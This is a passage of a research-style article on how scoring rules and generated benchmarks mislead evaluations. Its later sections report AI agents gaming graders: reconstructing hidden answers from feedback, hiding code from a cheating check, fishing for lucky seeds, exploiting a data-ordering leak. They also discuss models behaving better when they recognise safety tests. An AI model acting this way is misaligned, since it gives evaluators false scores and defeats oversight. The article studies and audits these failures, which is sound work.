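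Some repairs keep the adjustment but limit its effect on the score. Kim and colleagues proposed adjusting a segment only if the detector flags at least *K*% of it. With *K* = 20, the 5% detector almost never reaches that threshold, and its F1 falls to 0.05. But a detector that flags 25% of all points at random reaches it in about nine segments out of ten and has an F1 of about 0.28. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) points out that testers could instead compute precision before the adjustment. In the example, this gives the 5% detector an F1 of about 0.1, because precision then compares its false alarms with only the 25 points it actually found.

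Practice has changed slowly. The 2024 paper on data augmentation still said that most methods used point adjustment, but *RATFM* (2025) and *PaAno* reject it and report measures that need no threshold for flagging anomalies. Two common ones are VUS-ROC, based on how often anomalous points score higher than normal ones, and VUS-PR, based on precision at every level of recall. Both tolerate small errors in timing.

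Lyu tested whether random scores can still match real detectors under the newer measures. He used 250 series, each with a single anomaly, from an archive that Wu and Keogh published as a better benchmark. A random score counted as a match if it reached 90% of the best result from six standard detectors. With one attempt per series, random scores matched the detectors on 4% of the series under VUS-ROC and 2% under VUS-PR. When Lyu kept the best of 41 attempts, these shares rose to 60% and 8%. Under affiliation F1, which gives credit for flags near an anomaly, the share rose from 11% to 98%.

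Lyu's explanation is that a random score effectively gets a single draw on a series with one short anomaly, so its VUS-ROC varies widely and some attempts score high by luck. Precision varies much less, because the precision of random guessing stays close to the share of anomalous points, which was typically 0.34%. But Lyu picked the best attempt separately for each series. A researcher who reports the best of 41 seeds for the whole archive would gain much less, because good and bad luck largely cancel out over 250 series.

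### Unsolvable puzzles that count as failures

A scoring rule can also make every method look equally bad. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave generated puzzles of increasing size to reasoning models, language models that write out long chains of thought before they answer. A simulator checked the moves, and a response counted as correct only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to nearly zero, and Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack generalisable reasoning.

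In one of the puzzles, River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents must cross a river in a boat that holds *k* people. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people for puzzles with two or three pairs and three people for larger ones. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. The study had included these impossible puzzles and scored every response to them as a failure.

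No puzzle with six or more pairs has a solution. Under the original rule, noticing this earns nothing, because no response to these puzzles can score, and even a perfect solver's accuracy would drop to zero at six pairs. If the rule also accepted "no solution" as an answer, a program could get full marks on these puzzles by counting the pairs and answering "no solution" whenever there are more than five. Lawsen complains that models lost marks for correctly recognising impossible puzzles, but he gives no example of a model recognising one.

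Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs from a revised version of their paper. They explain that such puzzles work best with a boat for four, which changes the problem too much for a test of planning. They maintain that their conclusion stands because the models mostly failed with only three pairs. Because that puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings, this is a good answer to Lawsen's objection for the models they tested.

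*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated the experiment with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used only solvable puzzles. When the boat held four, the model reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs. It struggled most with four and five pairs when the boat held three.

The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the same puzzle, counts 2<sup>2*n*+1</sup> possible arrangements of people and boat for *n* pairs, or 2<sup>201</sup> for 100 pairs, before excluding unsafe ones. But with a boat that holds four, a simple routine solves the puzzle at any size: two pairs cross and one pair comes back, repeating until everyone is over. This takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs and never separates an actor from their agent. A model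 that finds this routine needs almost no planning, so its success at 100 pairs is weak evidence against Apple's conclusion.

### Answer length in Tower of Hanoi

A second puzzle in the Apple study led to a dispute about what counts as an answer. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 255 for 8 disks and 32,767 for 15. The models had to write out every move.

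Lawsen estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens. At that rate, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the study's limit of 64,000, but a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. However, the limit cannot explain most of the collapse, which began at seven or eight disks, because an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens.

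Lawsen, whose comment was largely the work of the language model Claude Opus, accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit. He argues that the models chose to stop early, citing one that broke off a solution "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models usually made their first illegal move early, at around move 40 with eight disks. This is strong evidence against Lawsen's explanation, because a model that was only abbreviating would make no mistake before it stopped.

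The all-or-nothing rule makes the collapse look more sudden than it may be. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle, would complete 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. Its score collapses even though its accuracy per move stays the same. The score would not collapse if it counted the correct moves before the first error. However, a constant error rate doesn't fit all of the data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

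Lawsen also tried a different rule. He asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they succeeded with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. But Tower of Hanoi has a recursive solution that fits in a few lines of code, which Shojaee and colleagues think is probably in the models' training data. Remembering those lines is enough when the answer is a program, but knowing the method seems to help very little when the answer is a list of moves. The models did no better on that task when Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt.

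The two rules therefore measure different capabilities, so neither result refutes the other. As a compromise, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still had trouble at around eight disks, so the length of a single answer was not the only problem.

### Credit for doing nothing

Point adjustment rewards random action, while other rules reward inaction. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents as customer service staff. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has access to a database and a written policy. After the conversation, the scoring program compares the database with the state it should be in. In some tasks, it also checks whether the agent's replies contain required text.

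In one task, a customer asks for a refund, and the agent should look up the booking and refuse if the ticket isn't refundable. Refusing leaves the database unchanged, but so does never looking anything up. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returns immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Yao and colleagues had reported that agents based on leading models such as GPT-4o passed fewer than half of the tasks.

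The do-nothing agent looks even better under pass^k, a reliability measure that Yao and colleagues introduced. This measure is the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all *k* attempts. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time at every airline task has a pass^1 of 80% but a pass^8 of 0.8<sup>8</sup>, or 17%. The do-nothing agent behaves the same way every time, so it scores 38% for any *k* and beats the other agent at *k* = 8. Real agents succeed consistently at some tasks and fail consistently at others, so their scores fall more slowly as *k* grows than the 80% agent's does.

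To remove the marks an agent gets for doing nothing, a tester could pair each non-refundable ticket with a refundable one and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that does nothing would then score zero on these pairs, and one that reads the booking would not lose any marks. Requiring a record of the lookup would be easier, but an agent could look up the booking and ignore the result.

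### Sparse autoencoder metrics tested on known features

The rules so far compare an answer with a known truth. In research on the inner workings of language models, nobody knows the truth, so researchers score their tools with substitutes. A generator can help test these substitutes.

A language model's internal state at each token is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Many researchers assume that each concept the model represents, called a *feature*, corresponds to a direction in the space of possible states, and that each state is a sum of the few active features. There are more features than dimensions, so the directions overlap. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network designed to separate them. Its encoder converts the state into a longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero, and its decoder rebuilds the state from the nonzero ones. If each latent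 matches one feature, researchers can see which concepts a model is using and switch them off one at a time.

Training rewards an SAE for rebuilding the state accurately, which doesn't guarantee that its latents match any features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, therefore generate artificial states from 16,384 features that they choose themselves. Each feature is a random direction **d**<sub>*i*</sub> in a space of 768 dimensions. To imitate the way that "golden retriever" implies "dog", they arrange 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is and two features with the same parent are never active together. The generator decides which features are active (34 on average), draws a strength *c*<sub>*i*</sub> for each, and adds them up with a constant offset **b**:

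$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_{i=1}^{16384} c_i\,\mathbf{d}_i+\mathbf{b}.$$

The SAE receives only **x**. The testers then match its latents to the true features. One measure of quality is the average similarity between matched directions, and another is how accurately each latent's activity indicates whether its feature is active.

The Matching Pursuit SAE reconstructed the states best but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, its reconstruction improved while its recovery got worse. Exploiting the overlap therefore raises a reconstruction score but lowers a recovery score.

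Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used the same generator to check the metrics in SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs, which he had helped to write. He trained 35 SAEs of five types and computed how well each metric's ranking agreed with the ranking by similarity to the true features. Three metrics could be adapted to artificial data:

- Sparse probing tests how well a classifier can detect a concept from a few latents.
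- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents that matter most to one concept and checks that related concepts suffer less.
- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two concepts, such as profession and gender. It switches off the latents most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears.

For each metric, the tester must choose how many latents to use or switch off. The table gives the rank correlation with the truth, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is a complete reversal.

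| Metric | Number of latents | Correlation at each number |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, for combinations of features | 1, 4, 16 | 0.55, 0.65, 0.82 |
| TPP | 10, 100, 500 | −0.03, 0.46, 0.60 |
| SCR | 10, 100, 500 | 0.65, −0.15, −0.64 |

With SCR, changing the number of latents switched off can nearly reverse a fairly good ranking. Even at the standard setting of 10, a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones, possibly because a perfect SAE represents the unwanted concept with a single latent, so switching off ten also removes nine that had little to do with it. The problem with TPP is different. At its standard setting of 10, it tracked quality better on features that the SAEs had no room to learn (0.42) than on those they could learn (−0.03).

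Sparse probing agreed best with the truth. But with 16 latents and single features, almost every trained SAE scored above 99%, even though their similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing also doesn't use the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder of an SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 model, its sparse probing score barely changed (0.857 against 0.858), while its score on SCR, one of the metrics that correlated worst with the truth, fell from 0.208 to about zero.

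### How far the synthetic results carry over

The best evidence that these findings apply to real language models comes from Chanin's tests on Gemma 2, which did not use the generator. TPP and SCR, two metrics that had looked unreliable on artificial features, also gave implausible results on this real model. Their scores with 500 latents fell as he trained four SAEs on it, as if training made the SAEs worse.

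The exact correlations carry over less well. When Chanin changed how often the artificial features were active or how much their strength varied, SCR's correlation with the truth at the standard setting ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Each correlation comes from only five SAEs, so chance explains part of the range. Rankings of the SAEs are also unstable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the Matryoshka type recovered features best, but it came last of four types in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which used the same generator with other settings and a somewhat different measure of similarity.

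Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their benchmark as a minimum requirement. Their generator makes features linear by construction, as SAEs assume, so an SAE that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. This is plausible but not certain, because features in a real model might be arranged in directions that are easier to separate than random ones. Success on the benchmark is less informative than failure, since real features may not be linear, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn of "unknown unknowns". They also note that the benchmark reproduces several known results from real models. But they chose its settings to produce realistic training, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

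### When a shortcut changes the ranking

A shortcut changes a ranking only if some methods gain more from it than others. The impossible River Crossing puzzles lowered every model's score by the same amount, so they didn't change the ranking. Point adjustment can change the ranking because it adds 0.63 to the random detector's F1, while a detector that already scores 0.9 can gain at most 0.1.

Where a rule gives partial credit, the mix of tasks can decide which agent ranks higher. Suppose agent A handles half of the τ-bench tasks that require a change to the database and never makes a change when none is needed. Agent B handles 70% of the tasks that require a change but wrongly makes one in 40% of the others. If 38% of the tasks require no change, as the do-nothing result suggests for the airline tasks, A scores 69% and B 66%. If only 6% require none, as in retail, A scores 53% and B 69%.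 A's caution is a virtue when a customer isn't entitled to a refund, but how much it raises the score depends on how many such customers the benchmark's designers included.

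## What changes when a language model writes the tasks?

People decided how many τ-bench customers are entitled to a refund, and anyone can count those customers. When a language model writes the tasks, it makes many such choices itself. If a maze generator puts every exit in the east wall, testers can see that rule in its code. A language model has no equivalent code to read, so testers can find similar patterns only by examining the tasks it produces.

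### From specification to stored answer

A model-written benchmark starts from seed questions or a specification. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) condense an existing benchmark into a "domain card" that lists its topics and typical terms, then ask several models to write new questions from the card. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe BenchMaker, a program that needs only a short description of the ability to be tested. The model then lists the topics itself, so the benchmark leaves out any topic the model doesn't list.

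When a language model writes test questions, its style carries over into them. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked three models to write texts for a translation test and told them to vary topic, length and style. Each model's texts still resembled each other, even on entirely different topics, more than they resembled the other two models' texts. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in Bemba, a language of Zambia, its texts scored 36 out of 100 for overlap in character sequences with each other, and 32 to 33 with the other models' texts.

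The next step is to filter the questions. *BenchBench* has a panel of at least ten models answer every question, then drops any question that a program or a judging model flags as ambiguous or wrongly answered. BenchMaker writes five candidates at a time and keeps the one whose vocabulary differs most from that of earlier questions. Such filters remove only the faults that the filtering model can detect.

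The model that writes the tasks usually writes the reference answers too. BenchMaker has the model solve its own question several times. If the most common result differs from the reference answer, the model compares the two derivations and picks one. This catches occasional mistakes but not those the model makes every time.

Models are also poor judges of difficulty. When Yuan and colleagues asked the model that wrote their language-understanding questions to rate how difficult they were, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.09 with how often other models failed. Measuring difficulty by how often the writing model's own attempts disagreed with the stored answer raised the correlation to 0.42. But this measures difficulty for the writing model, and a wrong stored answer also makes a question look hard. In mathematics, improving the stored answers lowered the error rate on the hardest questions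 from 55% to 43%.

### Cost, coverage and speed

With GPT-4o mini as the writer, a BenchMaker question costs about half a cent and takes 0.38 minutes. A set of 500 costs about $2.50 and takes about three hours if the program writes the questions one after another. Models can also write tests where few human writers are available, such as tests in Bemba. For *BenchBench*, models wrote 16,669 questions on computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs, including some in Chinese and some with images.

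Checking the questions costs far more than writing them. Yuan and colleagues manually reviewed 80 BenchMaker questions and found three with wrong answers and three that were confusing. For *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) paid $1,744 for 1,242 human answers to model-written questions, or about $1.40 each.

The best evidence for BenchMaker is that 21 language models scored much the same on its questions as on MMLU-Pro, an established test, with a correlation of 0.969. But the models range from small ones such as Phi-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and almost any sensible test would separate models that different. GPT-4o mini, which wrote the questions, was not one of the 21, so the correlation can't show whether it would have had an advantage.

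### Human and model versions of the same datasets

Gill and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate parts of two reading tests, CondaQA and DROP. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands negation. It asks each question about a passage and three edited versions of it. One version rewords the negation, one changes what it applies to, and one removes it. A model gets credit for the set only if it answers correctly for all four passages. DROP asks questions that require counting, comparing or calculating with facts from a passage.

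Even after several rounds of new prompts, only 73% of GPT-4 Turbo's CondaQA questions and 89% of its DROP questions met the original guidelines. Gill and colleagues used only the valid questions for the comparison.

| Model | CondaQA bundles, human | CondaQA bundles, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
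| o3-mini | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The CondaQA columns give the percentage of bundles solved, and the DROP columns give the average word overlap with the correct answer (F1, from 0 to 100). On DROP, every model scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated questions. On CondaQA, Llama fell from first place to last. The three models that improved on CondaQA all come from OpenAI, as does the model that wrote the questions, which suggests that models do better on questions written by a model from the same developer. But the percentages imply only about 44 bundles, so each percentage has a standard error of 7 or 8 points, and the new order could be due to chance.

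The DROP result is firmer, but the change of writer may not be its only cause. DROP's original writers had to find questions that an older reading program got wrong, but GPT-4 Turbo did not have this requirement. Gill and colleagues removed generated questions on which fewer than two of three people agreed, and the human-written questions did not go through this filter. They also suspect that their prompts, which split the writing into small steps, made the questions more valid but easier.

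Human review did not reveal the difference in difficulty. Sixteen language researchers compared human-written and generated items without knowing which was which, and in most categories they preferred the generated items more often. They judged how well each item followed the guidelines, which an easy question can do perfectly.

A test can be easier without containing a shortcut. If all models' scores rise equally, the only effect is that the benchmark has less room to measure further improvement. To look for a shortcut, a tester could remove the passages and see how many questions a model still answers correctly.

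### When the writer takes its own test

A model that writes a test may find it easier than its rivals do. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), largely the team behind BenchMaker, used its method to have seven models each write a benchmark and answer all seven. Because benchmarks differ in difficulty, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own benchmark minus the same ratio on a human-written one:

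$$B(M)=\frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{own}}(M)}{\overline{\mathrm{acc}}_{\text{own}}}-\frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{human}}(M)}{\overline{\mathrm{acc}}_{\text{human}}}.$$

If a model scores 60% on its own test, where the average score is 50%, and 66% on the human-written test, where the average is 60%, its self-bias is 60/50 − 66/60 = 1.2 − 1.1 = 0.1. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

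To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of a human-written benchmark at a time. In mathematics, having the model rephrase the questions gave a bias of 0.021. Using the model's questions, with another model standing in for the human who rewords and answers them, gave 0.025. Keeping the human questions but using the model's answers as the key gave 0.092. With such a key, a model gets a point when it repeats its own mistake on the test. The three figures add up to more than the total bias of 0.103, so the causes overlap, but wrong answers clearly matter most.

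This undermines an argument in favour of BenchMaker. Yuan and colleagues show mathematically that wrong stored answers don't change which of two models comes out ahead on average. Their proof assumes that both models match the wrong answers equally often. Let *K* be the share of questions with wrong stored answers, *θ* a model's true accuracy on the others, and *p* the probability that it matches a wrong one. The expected difference between the scores of models A and B is then

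$$(1-K)(\theta_A-\theta_B)+K(p_A-p_B).$$

Suppose model A wrote the tasks, 10% of the stored answers are wrong, and A matches 70% of those wrong answers while model B matches 20%. If A is 4 points less accurate than B on the tasks with correct stored answers, it still scores 1.4 points higher overall.

The human benchmark is also an imperfect reference. Some of the seven models did worse than expected on nearly every generated test, which *Silencer* attributes to those models having seen the human questions in training. An inflated score on the human benchmark makes a model's self-bias look smaller than it is.

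### Separating a strong model from a favoured one

If each model writes a test and takes all the tests, the scores form a matrix. Let *s*(A, B) be model A's score on tasks written by B. Suppose that it equals A's strength plus the ease of B's tasks, plus a bonus when a model takes its own test. Comparing A's lead over B on the two tests then gives

$$[s(A,A)-s(B,A)]-[s(A,B)-s(B,B)]=\text{bonus}_A+\text{bonus}_B.$$

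Suppose two models each write a test, and both models take both tests. Comparing one model's lead over the other across the two tests cancels out differences in the models' strength and the tests' ease. A model that is only stronger leads by the same amount on both tests, while a favoured one leads by more on its own. This comparison gives only the sum of the two models' bonuses on their own tests, so telling which model is stronger requires a third test, written by someone or something unrelated to either.

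Xu and colleagues collected such a matrix for translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. Each of three models wrote 200 texts per language, and all three translated them. The model that wrote each text also graded its translations. The table gives the average rank, where lower is better.

| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
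| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Every model comes first on its own benchmark. Gemini leads Claude by 0.34 on Gemini's benchmark and trails it by 0.33 on Claude's, so the advantages the two models get on their own benchmarks add up to about 0.68. When two models are compared on the third model's benchmark, Gemini leads Claude by 0.27, and Gemini leads GPT and GPT leads Claude by much smaller margins. Gemini therefore looks strongest, although the third model's benchmark may have quirks of its own in each case.

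The advantage comes from both the texts and the grading, because the same model wrote the texts and graded the translations. Claude's rank on its own benchmark was 0.55 better than its average rank on the other two. When an unrelated scoring program graded the translations, this advantage shrank to 0.09. GPT-4.1's advantage shrank only from 0.29 to 0.24, so most of it came from the texts.

This is partly because the models wrote texts they could translate. When Gemini had to supply a translation along with each Bemba text, the scoring program's error score for its translations fell from 8.5 to 2.7. Garbled writing also contributed. In Bemba and Aymara, 22% of Gemini's texts repeated phrases over and over, and models translated their own garbled texts better than rival models did. Such faults are probably rarer in widely used languages, where all three models scored nearly perfectly and Xu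 and colleagues could hardly measure self-bias.

*BenchBench* found mostly small effects when models answered questions written by their own family. The fullest comparison covers computer science questions in English, written by eight models from different families and answered by 12 models. Zheng and colleagues report how much better each family did on its own questions than on the others', and warn that some families may write harder questions. Their figures allow a rough correction for this, which subtracts how much easier or harder all 12 models found the same questions. All values are in percentage points.

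| Family | Own models, own minus other questions | Whole panel, same comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | +2.7 | −1.0 |
| Grok | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Qwen | −3.1 | −4.2 | +1.1 |
| Llama | +1.0 | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| Doubao | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.2 |

After correcting for difficulty, Qwen does slightly better than expected on its own questions. It seemed to be at a disadvantage before the correction because those questions were hard for every model. Most of the remaining differences are small enough to be chance, except Claude's. Harder questions explain only a third of its deficit, and with 243 questions the standard error is below 3 points. The correction is rough because the panel figures cover only questions that a program can mark.

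*BenchBench* may show less self-bias than *Silencer* because it removes questions whose stored answers look wrong. If so, checking the answers with other models would reduce self-bias more than rewriting the questions in a neutral style.

### Answers in the supporting files

Tasks for AI agents come with files as well as questions, and a model that writes the files already has the answer. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a study of how AI agents and people can do research together, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 build benchmarks for research agents. In each round, it wrote ten tasks, including the evidence files and marking criteria. Solver models attempted the tasks, and a judging model reviewed the benchmark. The next round started from the hardest version that had passed the review.

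The judge found that one of these benchmarks leaked its answers. The solver had to read authors' replies to peer reviewers and notice where the authors dodged a request. A file that should have held only tables and figures contained the note "This table does NOT include MViT-B or Uniformer-B as requested." A solver that read the note no longer had to compare the reply with the request. Simple baselines scored close to the maximum, although the benchmark's specification put their expected score below 0.6.

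A tester could not have detected the leak from the scores alone, because solvers also score near the maximum on easy tasks. The tester could measure the leak by deleting the notes, running the same solvers again and comparing the scores. Muse Spark 1.1 was both the writer and the judge, so it may overlook clues that it left in the files itself.

Rewarding low scores creates the opposite danger, that the language model may write impossible tasks, which no solver can pass. One version of a benchmark on replies to reviewers lowered Muse Spark's score to 47.4, the lowest in that run up to that point, but the judge rejected that version as infeasible.

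The tasks became much harder when people gave specific instructions. Muse Spark scored 84.4 on the best version of that benchmark built from a one-sentence brief, but 43.5 when the tasks were built from a detailed specification and chosen source material. The score of Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the construction, also dropped, from 83.1 to 65.9.

### Scenarios that look like tests

Safety tests often put a model in an invented situation, such as an office where it finds compromising emails, to see whether it misbehaves. If details give away that the situation is invented, the model can behave well for that reason alone. The hidden structure then indicates which behaviour the testers want to see.

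Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of recognition in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. They scored the responses by AUC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a simple human baseline. Both people and models recognised tests more easily in agent transcripts than in ordinary chats. Models were also far better than chance at identifying what a test was for.

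These figures are for models from the first half of 2025, and newer models may well be better at recognising tests. The figures also only measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked. While working on a task, a model with that ability may not consider whether it is being tested, or may consider it and act no differently.

If recognition does change behaviour, the measured rate of misbehaviour mixes two rates. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of the scenarios, misbehaves in a share *q* of those, and in a share *p* of the rest:

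$$\text{measured rate}=r\,q+(1-r)\,p.$$

With *p* = 10%, *q* = 0 and *r* = 80%, the measured rate is 2%. If more realistic scenarios lower *r* to 40%, the same model's rate triples to 6%. Similarly, a new model can look safer than its predecessor only because it recognises more of the scenarios. A model can also look less safe than it is, if it treats an obviously artificial scenario as a game and does things it would not do in a real situation.

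Starting from real records can make scenarios more realistic. Li and colleagues did this for HackBench, which tests whether a model can spot cheating in the logs of research agents. Agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it, so the researchers had few natural cases. To create more, they had a model, GLM-5.2, insert cheating commands into logs of honest work and change the later output to match. Two other models checked the results, and people settled the cases where the two disagreed. The final set has 128 logs with inserted cheating and 41 with natural cases.

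Even so, the inserted commands may differ in style from the agent's own, which could let a monitor pick them out. The natural cases don't have this problem, but GPT-5.6 Sol screened the logs for them and is also one of the monitors under test, so any cheating it missed in the screening can't count against it.

Another approach is to give the agent a complete working environment. When progress stalled on a benchmark about repairing faulty training code, a person told Muse Spark to use whole source files instead of excerpts, set tasks that take several hours, and check how the repaired code behaves. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the best version of the benchmark with this advice, compared with 88.1 without it. Because the person suggested all three changes at once, the result doesn't show how much realism contributed, and it concerns ability, not recognition.

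Testers can check more directly whether models recognize their scenarios by mixing them with real records of similar work and asking several models to tell the two apart. They can then rewrite the scenarios that the models identify and run the tested model on both versions. If it misbehaves more often in the rewritten versions, and the rewriting didn't change the temptation or the stakes, then cues in the originals were probably lowering the measured rate of misbehavior.

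## What happens when the tested agent can search for the generator's regularities?

The centre-biased optimisers and the causal discovery algorithms that followed variance were finished programs when researchers tested them. They fitted their generators because of choices their designers had made earlier, and repeating the test would not have improved the fit. An AI agent can find a way to fit the generator during the test, even if it doesn't start with one. Given a coding task with a score, it can read the surrounding files, try an idea, keep it if the score rises, and repeat this for hours.

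When the agent can search, the method *M* it submits depends on the generator *G*. The agent tries many candidate methods, sees an estimated score for each, and submits the best. This can inflate the score through luck or through hidden structure. To see the effect of luck, suppose every candidate has a true score of 50, and each measurement adds a random error with a standard deviation of 5. The best of 10 measurements then averages about 58, the best of 100 about 63, and the best of 1,000 about 66. If the tester scores the winner again on fresh instances, its score falls back to about 50. Inflation from hidden structure remains on fresh instances from the same generator, because they share that structure.

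Neither requires an intention to cheat. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in a 2025 background page on cheating in evaluations that a measurement is invalid when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. Loopholes also make comparisons unfair to models that do the task as the evaluator intended.

### From an exposure to a misleading score

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of three steps. The benchmark exposes information or control that the agent wasn't supposed to have, the agent uses it, and testers then read the score as evidence of the intended capability. The first step can occur without the others. In one task, the expected results of a database operation were in a folder the agent could read, but the agent wrote a genuine program without looking at them, so its score was still valid.

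They measure the damage by the score gap, which they call the Mislead gap:

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}.$$

They compute it only where they have a suitable comparison, for example from a rerun with the shortcut removed.

Shao and colleagues' audit method, HackDetect, searches the record of a finished run for suspicious events. A language model then judges whether the record shows an exposure, its use and an effect on the score. They applied HackDetect to 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks, mostly by agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, with GPT-5.5 as the judge.

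### A causal generator that left its variables in order

The case closest to the earlier failures is in MLS-Bench, a suite in which AI systems try to improve machine-learning methods. One task was to recover a causal graph from data. The generator left the variables in causal order instead of shuffling them as usual, so no variable could be caused by a later one. An agent's program considered only earlier variables as possible parents of each variable, and the score rose from 0.018 to 0.639.

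With ten variables there are about 3.6 million possible orders, and the column numbers reveal a correct one. The program then only has to identify which earlier variables directly affect each variable, which ordinary regression can do. This leak doesn't depend on variance, so neither a varsortability of 0.5 nor standardised data would rule it out, but shuffling the columns would remove it. Reading the submitted code does little to expose the leak, because restricting the possible parents is a normal modelling choice when a researcher knows something about the order.

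The size of the gap, 0.621, is less certain than the mechanism. Shao and colleagues describe the change as a jump within one of the agent's turns, but elsewhere say they compared the result with shuffled or otherwise leak-free data. Only the comparison with leak-free data isolates the effect of the regularity. If 0.018 was the score of the agent's previous program, other changes to the code may have contributed to the rise.

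Two other cases were similar. In one, an agent worked out a simulated environment's random seed and could predict outcomes that were meant to be uncertain. In the other, a speed test reused its warm-up inputs during the timed part, so the agent's program could return stored results.

The researchers constructed all three probes to see whether their audit could explain such cases, so the probes don't show how often agents find regularities unprompted. Among 139 ordinary runs on MLS-Bench Lite, the judge found no misleading scores. If it missed none, the true rate is probably below about 2%. But it may have missed some, since Shao and colleagues consider generator regularities the hardest kind of exposure to detect.

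### What EdgeBench's builders found

Agents also found shortcuts while developers were building *EdgeBench* (2026), a ByteDance benchmark of 134 tasks on which agents work for at least 12 hours. Agents can submit their work repeatedly to a hidden grader and use its feedback. The developers searched the records for strategies that raised scores without the intended capability.

In one task, the agent had to predict the flow of a fluid behind a cylinder, and the grader reported the error for each case. Each error gave an equation involving the hidden answers. After more than 400 submissions, one agent had reconstructed the answers and scored a perfect 1.000 with a lookup table. The best submission based on physics scored 0.165.

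In another task, the grader tested a simulated walking robot on a single fixed episode. One run reached a return of 301.5 on that episode but averaged about 12 over 100 others. The fixed episode was as easy to exploit as a minimum fixed at 40. In the game NetHack, an agent removed a fixed random seed so that its scores would vary more and it could rely on a lucky result. Its best score in 311 submissions was 1,501, and its mean was 484.

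A fourth agent moved its code to a folder that the cheating check skipped and scored 0.980, while the best submission that used the intended approach scored 0.121. A fifth tried to look up the data online, but the builders had blocked network access.

The builders revised or removed the affected tasks, so the published model results exclude these cases. They also limited submissions, made feedback less detailed, and tested variable behaviour on several hidden seeds. But the learning curves in *EdgeBench* still plot the best score so far, so they partly reflect luck where scores are noisy.

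### Common faults and severe ones

Shao and colleagues sort exposures into five sources. The table covers 352 misleading runs from the audits with complete records. The last column gives every score gap they could calculate, including two from EdgeBench's builders and the one from the causal probe.

| Source of exposure | What the agent can use | Misleading runs | Score gaps |
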